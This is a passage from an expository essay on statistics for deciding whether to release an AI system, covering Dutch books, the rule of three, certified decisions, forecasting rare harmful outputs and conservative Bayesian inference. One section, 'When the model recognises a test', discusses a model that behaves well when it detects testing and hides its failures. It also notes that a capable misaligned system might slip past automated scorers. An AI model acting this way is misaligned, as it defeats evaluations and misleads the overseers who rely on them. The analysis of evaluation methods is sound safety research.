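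Peter Walley argued in a 1991 book that people shouldn't have to state a single probability. Someone who knows little might instead give a lower and an upper probability, such as 10% and 60%. Decision rules for sets of priors build on this idea. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, calls Walley's book a fine critique but defends single probabilities. He compares uncertainty to the distance to the moon, which exists even for people who don't know how to measure it. The comparison assumes that a person already has one exact degree of belief that could be measured, which Walley denied.

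### The Dutch book argument

Supporters of subjective priors also have a positive argument, based on bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes someone lose money whatever happens. Suppose a company's safety team says there is a 60% chance that a system is bad, while its product team says there is a 60% chance that it is good. If the company acts on both statements, it should be willing to pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the system is bad, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it is good. It would spend 120 and get back 100 either way.

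As Lindley explains, Bruno de Finetti showed that someone can avoid such losses if and only if the probabilities implied by their bets follow the rules of probability. His second argument uses penalties for inaccurate forecasts. The penalty for each statement is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The company's two statements have a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever kind of system it is. If the company had said 50% for each, the total would have been lower in either case, at 0.50.

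These arguments show why probabilities should be consistent, but consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A developer who is 99.9% sure that every system is harmless can avoid every Dutch book and still release many dangerous systems. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* therefore prioritizes two other requirements, that beliefs should approach the truth as data accumulate and that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time.

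Efron reports a frequentist reply that there are good practical reasons to solve problems one at a time without requiring all the answers to fit together. A fully consistent Bayesian would have to solve every problem at once, which is often impossible, and using a prior for one problem doesn't achieve that consistency. *Comment on article by Gelman* (Senn, 2008) makes the related point that working with priors doesn't by itself make an analysis coherent in Savage's and de Finetti's sense.

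Walley's approach also weakens the conclusion of the Dutch book argument. Suppose the company will pay at most 40 for either ticket but will sell one only for 60 or more. Buying both tickets costs it at most 80 and selling both earns it at least 120, while the pair pays out 100. Nobody can therefore make the company lose for certain, even though it hasn't committed to a single probability. The argument requires exact probabilities only if it also assumes that people must be willing to buy or sell a bet at the same price.

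### When to stop testing

Another argument for Bayesian methods is the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a test record doesn't depend on the plan for when to stop testing. Kadane objects that confidence intervals and significance tests violate this principle because they depend on the probabilities of events that didn't happen.

Suppose again that the only failure in 1,000 tests came on the last one, and that a tester wants to know whether the harm rate is below 0.003. If the tester planned to run exactly 1,000 tests, a system with a harm rate of 0.003 would have at most one failure about 20% of the time. If the tester planned to stop at the first failure, such a system would get through the first 999 tests without one only 4.97% of the time. At the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the harm rate is below 0.003 under the second plan but not under the first, although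 the two records are identical. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior under both plans.

A regulator has good reason to ask about the testing plan, even though it seems odd that a system's safety should depend on what the tester had in mind. Suppose a developer with Jeffreys' prior keeps testing and releases the system as soon as the posterior mean falls below 0.001, which could happen after 500 clean tests. A bad system would then be released about 14% of the time, compared with 1.8% if the developer had to run exactly 1,000 tests.

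If Jeffreys' prior accurately described the systems being tested, this would not be a mistake, because the posterior mean already allows for the bad systems that get through. But the developer chose the prior, and it may be wrong. Fixing the number of tests in advance limits how many bad systems the developer can release even if the prior is wrong. A regulator can follow the likelihood principle in forming their own beliefs and still require a fixed number of tests from a developer whose prior they don't trust.

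How analysts use the data can matter as much as when they stop collecting it. Efron describes a decision tree that predicted which heart-attack patients would die. It misclassified only one of the 30 deaths in the data, an apparent success rate of 96.7%. But the researchers had built the tree to fit those same patients, and correcting for this lowered the estimated rate to about 70%. He notes that the way the tree was built doesn't change the likelihood and so makes no difference to a Bayesian. AI developers can create the same problem by fixing each failure that testers find and then running the same tests again. Passing those tests is much weaker evidence about the harm rate than passing 1,000 new tests run after the last change to the system.

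## What can test results guarantee about a harm rate?

If the final version of a system passes 1,000 new tests without a failure, its harm rate is unlikely to be very high, though it may not be zero. A system that often fails would probably have failed at least once. An upper confidence bound expresses how high the rate could plausibly be as a number, so a simple rule is to release the system only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is below the break-even rate.

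### The rule of three

A system with harm rate *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper confidence bound is the harm rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

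In the worked case the bound is about 0.003, three times the break-even rate, so the developer withholds the system. The bound falls below 0.001 after 2,995 clean tests. The cautious tester who used the 5% significance level needed the same number, because both procedures use the same calculation. If some tests fail, the bound is the harm rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

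| Failures | Bound after 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.0063 | about 6,290 |

Unlike acting on the estimate, this rule accounts for how much testing was done. The developer would release a system with two failures in 7,000 tests, which has a bound of 0.0009, but would withhold one with no failures in 1,000 tests.

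### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the method. If testers assessed many systems this way, the bound would be at or above the true harm rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the harm rates were. This doesn't mean that a particular system with a clean record has a 95% chance of having a harm rate below 0.003.

In the earlier example where 900 of 1,000 submitted systems were bad, 17% of the systems with clean records were bad. Their harm rate is 0.004, so the bound of 0.003 is too low for them. The bounds for all the other systems are correct, so only 1.6% of the 1,000 assessments give a wrong bound. The guarantee applies to the error rate across all assessments, but a regulator deciding on release is looking at a system with a clean record, and the bound is wrong for 17% of those.

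After 1,000 clean tests, someone with a uniform prior would conclude that the harm rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.003. They would still release the system, because their posterior mean, 0.000998, is below break-even. The confidence-bound rule compares a pessimistic value of the harm rate with break-even, whereas the Bayes rule in the worked case uses the posterior mean. After a clean record, the pessimistic value is about three times the posterior mean under a uniform prior, so the confidence-bound rule needs about three times as many tests.

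### What the rule costs

With 1,000 tests, the confidence-bound rule never allows release, even if no test fails. With 2,995 tests, it allows release only if no test fails. A bad system then has about a six-in-a-million chance of passing, but a good one has only a 55% chance.

The confidence-bound rule's largest average regret is 0.42, at a harm rate of about 0.0004. That is about twice the largest average regret of "release if no test fails", which is 0.20 with only 1,000 tests. The confidence-bound rule does worse despite using three times as many tests because it withholds so many systems that are safe enough to release.

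A regulator might accept that drawback to guarantee that any system above break-even has at most a 5% chance of release. But the 5% is the same whether exceeding break-even would be a nuisance or a disaster. The loss affects the rule only through the break-even rate, so we need a further argument to judge how valuable the guarantee is.

### Attaching a guarantee to a decision

The economists Andrews and Chen make one such argument in *Certified Decisions* (2025, revised October 2026). They consider an analyst who recommends an action and reports an upper bound on its loss, called a certificate. The certificate must be at least as large as the actual loss in at least a fraction 1 − *α* of repeated data sets. With *α* = 0.05, this is a 95% guarantee about the decision's loss rather than the harm rate.

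An analyst can produce a certificate from any confidence bound. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound allows harm rates from 0 to 0.003, so releasing has a loss of at most 3, while withholding has a loss of 1. Under the confidence-bound rule, the analyst chooses the action with the smaller worst-case loss, which here is withholding. The rule is therefore minimax loss applied only to the harm rates within the bound. Ordinary minimax loss also includes a harm rate of 1, so an analyst who uses it will never release the system, however many tests it has passed.

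Andrews and Chen prove that analysts don't need any method other than choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over a confidence set. For every way of producing certified decisions, some confidence set gives certificates that are at least as tight (apart from an arbitrarily small allowance for problems where no action is exactly best). To prove this, they take all the harm rates at which the recommended action's loss would be within the certified bound. These rates form a valid confidence set, and applying the method to that set can't loosen the certificate.

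The recipe also works with regret, but it can give a different answer. After 1,000 clean tests, the largest regret for any harm rate within the bound is 2 for releasing and 1 for withholding. Releasing has the smaller maximum regret once the bound falls below 0.002, which takes 1,497 clean tests, compared with 2,995 when the recipe uses loss. So two regulators who agree on the 95% level and the test results can still disagree about release if one uses loss and the other uses regret.

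### How much can a wrong certificate cost?

The next step is to limit the expected loss of someone who relies on certificates. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and a safe default action has a known loss of *C*. A decision maker adopts the analyst's recommendation only if its certificate is at most *C*, and otherwise takes the default. Andrews and Chen show that the expected loss is then at most

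*C* + *α*(1 − *C*).

When the certificate is valid, the decision maker's loss is at most *C* whether or not they adopt the recommendation. The certificate is wrong with probability at most *α*, and the loss is then at most 1, which is 1 − *C* more than the default.

To apply this to the worked case, we need an upper limit on the loss. Suppose everyone agrees that the harm rate can't exceed 1 in 200. The loss from releasing is then at most 5. Dividing all losses by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, with *C* = 0.2 for withholding. With *α* = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24. This is at most 0.04 more than the loss from always withholding, and the developer accepts it in return for the chance of a much smaller loss if the system is safe. A 99% bound would reduce this maximum excess to 0.008 but require 4,603 clean tests.

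The general formula is cautious because it has to hold for every problem with a valid certificate, so it allows for a wrong certificate always coinciding with the greatest possible loss. In the worked case, the rule's expected loss after 2,995 tests never exceeds about 0.201, because a system only slightly above break-even might pass but would cause little loss, and a very dangerous one would almost certainly fail.

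Without the agreed limit on harm rates, the formula is almost useless here. The loss from releasing could be 1,000, and the guarantee would be about 51 times the loss from withholding.

### Guarantees without a limit on losses

For problems like this, Andrews and Chen offer a second kind of certificate. The actual loss divided by this certificate must average no more than 1 over repeated data sets. Someone who adopts a recommendation only when the certificate is at most *C* has an expected loss of at most 2*C*, even if losses have no upper limit.

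These certificates use e-values, which are payoffs from imaginary bets. For each harm rate *p*, suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 1/(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ if all 1,000 tests pass, and nothing otherwise. The bet is fair if the true harm rate is *p*, so a large payoff is evidence against that rate. If all the tests pass, the ticket for a rate of 0.001 pays 2.7 and the one for 0.004 pays 55. We then divide the loss from releasing at each harm rate by the payoff of its ticket. The loss is 1 at a rate of 0.001 and 4 at 0.004, so the ratios are 1/2.7, or 0.37, and 4/55, or 0.07. The certificate is the largest ratio over all harm rates, which is about 0.37.

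This is below the loss of 1 from withholding, so the developer releases the system after 1,000 clean tests. With this kind of certificate, 368 clean tests would be enough, but the guarantee is correspondingly weaker because it allows an expected loss of up to 2, twice that of withholding. The expected loss of the rule "release after 368 clean tests" is actually at most 1.69, which occurs at a harm rate of about 0.0037.

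### Who has to trust whom

The decision maker doesn't need to share the analyst's aims or understand the statistics, as long as the certificates are valid, which makes the approach attractive for a regulator who receives results from a developer. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could back up a certificate with insurance. Before anyone sees the data, the analyst offers to pay 1 if the loss exceeds the certificate, for a premium of *α*. The analyst doesn't lose money on average if the certificate is valid, but would lose money to anyone who noticed that it wasn't. To settle such a claim for an AI release, someone would have to measure the true harm rate afterwards, which might take a long time if failures are rare.

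### Between the threshold and the Bayes rule

Someone who cared only about the worst case would ignore even valid certificates, because always withholding has a loss of exactly 0.2, while adopting could bring the expected loss to 0.24. Andrews and Chen therefore consider a decision maker who also has a prior and minimises a weighted average of the expected loss under that prior and the worst expected loss that a valid certificate allows.

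Their result assumes that the person sees the certificate and decides from it alone, and that the analyst has at least two possible recommendations, such as full and restricted release. It also assumes that the person expects higher losses when certificates are higher, but is optimistic enough to expect a loss below *C* when the certificate equals *C*. There is then an optimal rule that either never adopts or has three parts:

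- Adopt for certain if the certificate *r* is at most *C*.
- Adopt with probability (1 − *C*)*t*/(*r* − *C*), or for certain if this exceeds 1, when *r* is above *C* but the person's own expected loss is still below *C*.
- Take the default if the person's own expected loss is *C* or more.

The number *t* stays the same or falls as the person puts more weight on the worst case. If the weight is large enough, the optimal rule is never to adopt.

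Suppose a regulator expects the true loss to be, on average, a quarter of the certificate. With *C* = 0.2, the Bayes rule releases the system if the certificate is below 0.8, while the confidence-bound rule releases it only if the certificate is 0.2 or less. After 1,000 clean tests the certificate is 0.6, so the Bayes rule releases the system and the confidence-bound rule withholds it. With *t* = 0.125, the compromise rule releases it with probability 0.1/0.4, or 25%. It would release the system for certain if the certificate were 0.3 or less.

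This gives even someone with a prior a reason to use something like the confidence-bound rule. It doesn't justify the 95% level, because *α* is fixed before the person's problem begins.

### How far can a clean record shift the odds?

The rule of three gives an upper bound for any number of tests, but with rare harms the bound may be too high to be useful. Kaur, in a July 2026 preprint from the research group of the company APIsec, examines how strongly a clean record can count in favour of a system. The paper compares an unsafe system that has harm rate *p* with a safe one that has half that rate. A clean record multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

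[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*/2).

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a procedure as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.77, so someone who began at 50% would end at 44%.

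The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Release then has the lower expected loss only if the tests shift the odds toward safety by a factor of at least 100. The table shows how many clean tests this takes and adds a final column to Kaur's figures.

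| Unsafe harm rate | Safe harm rate | Clean tests needed | Chance that the safe system passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 | 1% |

Waiting for a clean record is impractical because, as the last column shows, a safe system that fails half as often as an unsafe one will still almost certainly fail at least once in that many tests. A regulator could instead allow some failures, each of which doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, and require more tests to compensate. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a record of 15 failures in 30,000 tests also shifts the odds toward safe by a factor of about 100, and a safe system would average 15 failures in that many tests.

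The number of tests needed also depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. In the worked case, the bad system fails 20 times as often as the good one, and 1,210 clean tests shift the odds by a factor of 100. With that case's losses and even prior odds, 348 clean tests would be enough. Kaur's loss ratio is also hard to combine with two such similar rates. If the loss from releasing is proportional to the harm rate, a missed danger can be 100 times as bad as a delay only if the safe system is barely worth releasing. For example, with a break-even rate of 0.001, the safe rate would have to be about 0.00099.

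Changing these assumptions doesn't solve the problem for very rare harms, though. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 tests, a clean record can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. In that case, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

Testers can instead use a search that adapts to the system's responses. Suppose a skilled team would find a serious failure in 90% of unsafe systems but in only 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 tests without a failure. The team's success rates are hypothetical figures from Kaur. To estimate the 90% rate, a developer would have to try the team on a system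 already known to be dangerous, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports doing this. The whole search also counts as one trial, however many prompts the team uses, because each prompt depends on the earlier responses.

### When tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that test results are independent. But test designers often write several versions of the same request, and a system that handles one well will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group.

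With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 526 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.003 to about 0.006. If every group gave ten identical results, there would be only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be about 0.03. Kaur warns that this calculation is approximate and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. But any positive correlation makes a clean record more likely at a given harm rate.

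Published test results can be unclear about what was counted. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 harmful prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that the four are prompts, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a bad response but not the share of responses that were bad. The share of bad responses is closer to the harm rate, since users receive responses.

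A bound from test results is less reliable when a developer tests several systems and picks one that passed. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all exactly at the break-even rate, and runs 2,995 tests on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64% if the results are independent. Reporting only a version that passed makes the bound look much stronger than it is. Andrews and Chen discuss several methods for adjusting a bound when someone has picked the best-looking option. The bound also needs adjusting when a developer checks one system's results repeatedly as testing continues.

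### When tests differ from real use

A clean record guarantees nothing about kinds of use that the tests leave out. Suppose 10% of real use is of a kind that never appears in the tests. The confidence bound of 0.003 applies only to the other 90%, so the overall harm rate could still be as high as 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce this figure. Even if the untested share were only 1 in 1,000, harm from that share alone could raise the overall rate to the break-even point.

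Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts in the test sets scored about 0.18 for similarity to each other and less than 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The tests don't resemble ordinary use, as expected, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison, so we don't know how closely the tests resemble actual misuse.

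Small differences in how a request is worded can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the system. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. This overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but users will also try many wordings, and a test set with only the original would miss the problem.

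### When the scorer makes mistakes

A person or an automated scorer also has to judge whether each output is a serious failure. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, a test run with no detected failures limits the rate of detectable failures to 0.003 and the true harm rate to 0.006. The developer would then need about 6,000 tests with no detected failures to bring the bound on the true harm rate below the break-even rate.

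False alarms, by contrast, make a system look less safe than it is. If a scorer wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, even a perfectly safe system has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a flag. People can check the flagged outputs, but finding missed failures means reading the much larger number of outputs that the scorer passed.

Broadening the definition of a failure may help with rare harms. Kaur notes that a stricter scorer, which also counts borderline outputs, raises the measured rate and so reduces the number of tests needed. The developer then has to show how borderline outputs relate to the serious failures that the release decision is about. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as scorers, warn that such scorers make mistakes and might miss harmful outputs from a capable misaligned system.

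### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test violates several assumptions. If it recognises the test set and follows one policy throughout, the 1,000 results are not separate evidence about its behaviour in real use, because they may all reflect a single decision to behave well. Kaur argues that more tests, or even other kinds of evaluation, can't overcome this if every result depends on that decision.

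It also weakens the check on a dangerous reference system. Testers might find failures in 90% of reference systems that don't hide anything, then find none in a new system that hides its failures. The formula would still count that result as a ninefold shift in the odds.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. But a language model usually chooses its outputs at random, so a request that got a safe answer may still have had some chance of a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it produced its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

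Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden probabilities to forecast failures in a larger set of requests. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test request, then estimate how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. To do this, they fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extend it to the larger set. The line implies that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

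For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful output, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the probability will be about 0.2% for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer could make this forecast without having observed any harmful outputs.

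The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In most of the tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

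The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecasts were tested on at most 1,000 times as many requests as they were based on, and those requests came from the same source. A widely used system may receive billions of requests, and its users may change their requests as they learn what works.

If forecasts of a harm rate were similarly accurate, a forecast of 0.0005 would not justify release at a break-even rate of 0.001, because the true rate could easily be 0.005. A developer could require a forecast below 0.0001 to allow for a tenfold error, but some systems that met this requirement would still exceed the break-even rate. Unlike a confidence bound, a forecast has no guaranteed error rate when conditions change.

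### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

To use such forecasts, a developer first needs the probability of harm for each request. Angell and colleagues estimate it with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample outputs from that version, and weight each harmful output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 1 in 5,000. Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

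In their experiments, this method generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, with good results. But they appear to have split the requests at random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of the same originals, and new kinds of requests would be a harder test. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, and the experiments covered only small models and single exchanges.

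Researchers have tried other ways to estimate the probabilities of even rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, although Angell and colleagues note that its experiments concern the readability of stories from a small model, not safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the previous ones, the whole event has a 1 in a million chance, but a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of samples.

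The researchers tested several methods for estimating the probability that a model would choose a particular word or word fragment. They used models with one, two and four layers and checked the estimates against results from more than four billion random inputs. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events. The step-by-step method was less biased, but its errors varied more, and some of its estimates were far too low.

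When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the step-by-step method did about as well as the others or better. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that usually overestimated did best. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might therefore prefer that method, but overestimating on these small models doesn't guarantee that it would overestimate on a larger one.

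## Are there procedures between the frequentist and the Bayesian?

Several procedures between the frequentist and the Bayesian use only the prior information that an assessor is willing to defend. Evidence from outside a system's tests, such as design reviews or the record of earlier versions, may support one or two statements about the harm rate but not a whole prior. Minimax rules don't use such statements, while an ordinary Bayesian has to add many more before calculating anything.

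### A set of priors

Γ-minimax (gamma-minimax) replaces the single prior with a set of priors, called Γ. One finds each decision rule's largest average loss over the priors in the set, then chooses the rule for which this loss is smallest. The result is the Bayes rule if the set contains one prior, and plain minimax if it contains every prior. The statisticians Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed the idea in the early 1950s.

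Suppose a regulator will say only that the probability of a bad system is between 10% and 60%. The rule "release if no test fails" has a higher average loss for a bad system than for a good one, so its average loss is highest when that probability is 60%, where it reaches 0.77. The highest average loss is 0.85 for "release if at most one test fails" and 1 for "always withhold". The first rule has the lowest of these worst-case losses, so the regulator releases the system if no test fails. If the range went up to 95%, the regulator would always withhold. The lower limit of 10% makes no difference here, but it can if the regulator measures regret, because needless withholding adds most to average regret when bad systems are rare.

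### A cap on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a different compromise in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The decision maker guesses a prior from experience, considers only rules whose largest average loss is within a set amount of the minimax value, and chooses the one with the smallest average loss under the prior.

Suppose a developer guesses that the system has a 10% chance of being bad. The Bayes rule is then "release if at most one test fails", which has an average loss of 1.27 for a bad system. The minimax value is 1. If the developer will accept an average loss of at most 1.1, the Bayes rule is too risky. The best rule within this cap releases the system if no test fails, and with about 21% probability if one fails. If the 10% guess is right, the cap raises the average loss from 0.32 under the Bayes rule to 0.40.

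A cap of 1 would leave only "always withhold", the minimax rule, and a cap of 1.3 would have no effect, leaving the Bayes rule. Caps in between give intermediate rules, as Andrews and Chen's weighting of a prior against the worst case does. The cap can also represent doubt about the guessed prior. The rule with a cap of 1.1 is a Γ-minimax rule for someone who gives that prior a weight of about 70% and allows the other 30% to be any prior.

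### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Savage's postulates imply a single prior, so a supporter of sets of priors has to reject at least one postulate. An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests which one to reject. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, since red and black can't both have a probability below one half.

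In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms that allow such preferences. They kept the requirements that a person can rank all acts consistently and prefers an act that is at least as good in every state. They weakened the standard rule for mixtures, in which a coin toss decides between two acts. Under that rule, someone who prefers one act to another still does after both are mixed with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act has the same result in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

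Suppose a regulator thinks the probability that a system is bad is between 30% and 70%. A ticket that pays 100 if the system is bad has a lowest expected value of 30, and so does a ticket that pays 100 if it is good. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the tickets gives an expected value of 50 whether the system is good or bad, so mixing them removes the uncertainty about the expected value. Mixing a ticket with a fixed payment does not, which is why the axioms treat the two cases differently.

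Together with a technical continuity condition, the axioms hold exactly when a person judges each act by its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine a unique closed and convex set. This gives Γ-minimax with ordinary losses a foundation like the one Savage gave Bayesian decision theory. Neither result shows that the person's prior or set of priors reflects good evidence.

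### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers have developed a version of this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, for safety-critical software such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) credits the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example that there is an 80% chance that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor bases the decision on the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the tests.

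In the worked case, suppose the assessor states only a probability φ that the harm rate *p* is at most 0.0005. With a single prior, the developer releases the system if the posterior mean is below 0.001. After 1,000 clean tests, the posterior mean is

average of *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / average of (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

where both averages are over the prior. This is below 0.001 exactly when

average of (*p* − 0.001)(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ < 0.

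The most pessimistic prior puts its probability where the quantity inside this average is largest. That quantity rises until *p* is about 0.002 and falls afterwards. A system with a much higher harm rate would almost certainly have failed a test, and one with a lower rate would do less damage. The probability φ has to stay at or below 0.0005, so the pessimist puts all of it at 0.0005, and puts the remaining 1 − φ at 0.002. The release condition becomes

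φ × 0.0005 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ > (1 − φ) × 0.001 × 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰,

or 0.000303φ > 0.000135(1 − φ), which holds if φ is above about 31%. An assessor who can defend even a one-in-three chance that the harm rate is at most 0.0005 can therefore recommend release, without saying anything else about it.

| Clean tests | Smallest φ that allows release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |

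The last row shows how much the shape of a full prior can reduce the number of clean tests needed for release. A uniform prior also gives a 0.05% chance that the harm rate is at most 0.0005. Someone who uses the whole prior releases after 999 clean tests, while someone who defends only the 0.05% needs nearly 10,000. The difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability over rates above 0.0005.

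The assessor's statement also limits how far tests can lower the worst-case posterior mean. With the prior's lower block at 0.0005, that mean never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. If a serious failure were ten times worse, the break-even harm rate would be 0.0001, and no number of clean tests would justify release unless the assessor first defended a statement about lower harm rates.

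### Autonomous vehicles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation had earlier calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

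Zhao and colleagues instead supposed that developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the developers succeeded, the car needs 69 million miles of testing to reach a 95% posterior probability of being at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles. A conservative method can therefore need more testing than a confidence bound, or much less, depending on how strong the earlier evidence is.

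The assessor would need a basis for the 90%. The researchers suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. The assessor could then find out what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. Few AI developers have a comparable record, particularly for language models with no separate subsystem that can prevent every serious failure.

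The study also considers a tested system that changes before release. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is at least as safe. Version B then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality to meet the same standard. If the assessor is only 80% confident, version B needs about 170 million.

Testing version A for much longer can even increase the number of test miles B needs. The pessimistic prior includes a small chance that A is nearly perfect while B just misses the required standard. A very long clean record for A makes this case more probable, so B needs more miles to rule it out. Tests of A alone can't resolve the assessor's original doubt, which was about how the two versions compare.

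### Different questions have different worst priors

Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the most pessimistic for every question. A prior chosen as the worst for one question gives overly optimistic answers to others. The release condition above concerns the average harm rate, for which the pessimist puts the upper block at 0.002. Someone asking for the probability that the rate is above break-even should instead put the block just above 0.001, where a clean record is more likely than at 0.002.

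If φ is 10%, the worst-case posterior mean after 1,000 clean tests is 0.0016, so the developer should withhold. An analyst who instead uses the prior that is worst for the other question gets a mean of about 0.0009, and the developer releases. That prior would allow release for any φ above zero, because it gives no weight to rates noticeably above break-even. An analyst therefore has to choose the question before looking for the worst prior, and anyone reviewing an analysis described as "conservative" should check which question it answers.

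### What happens after a failure

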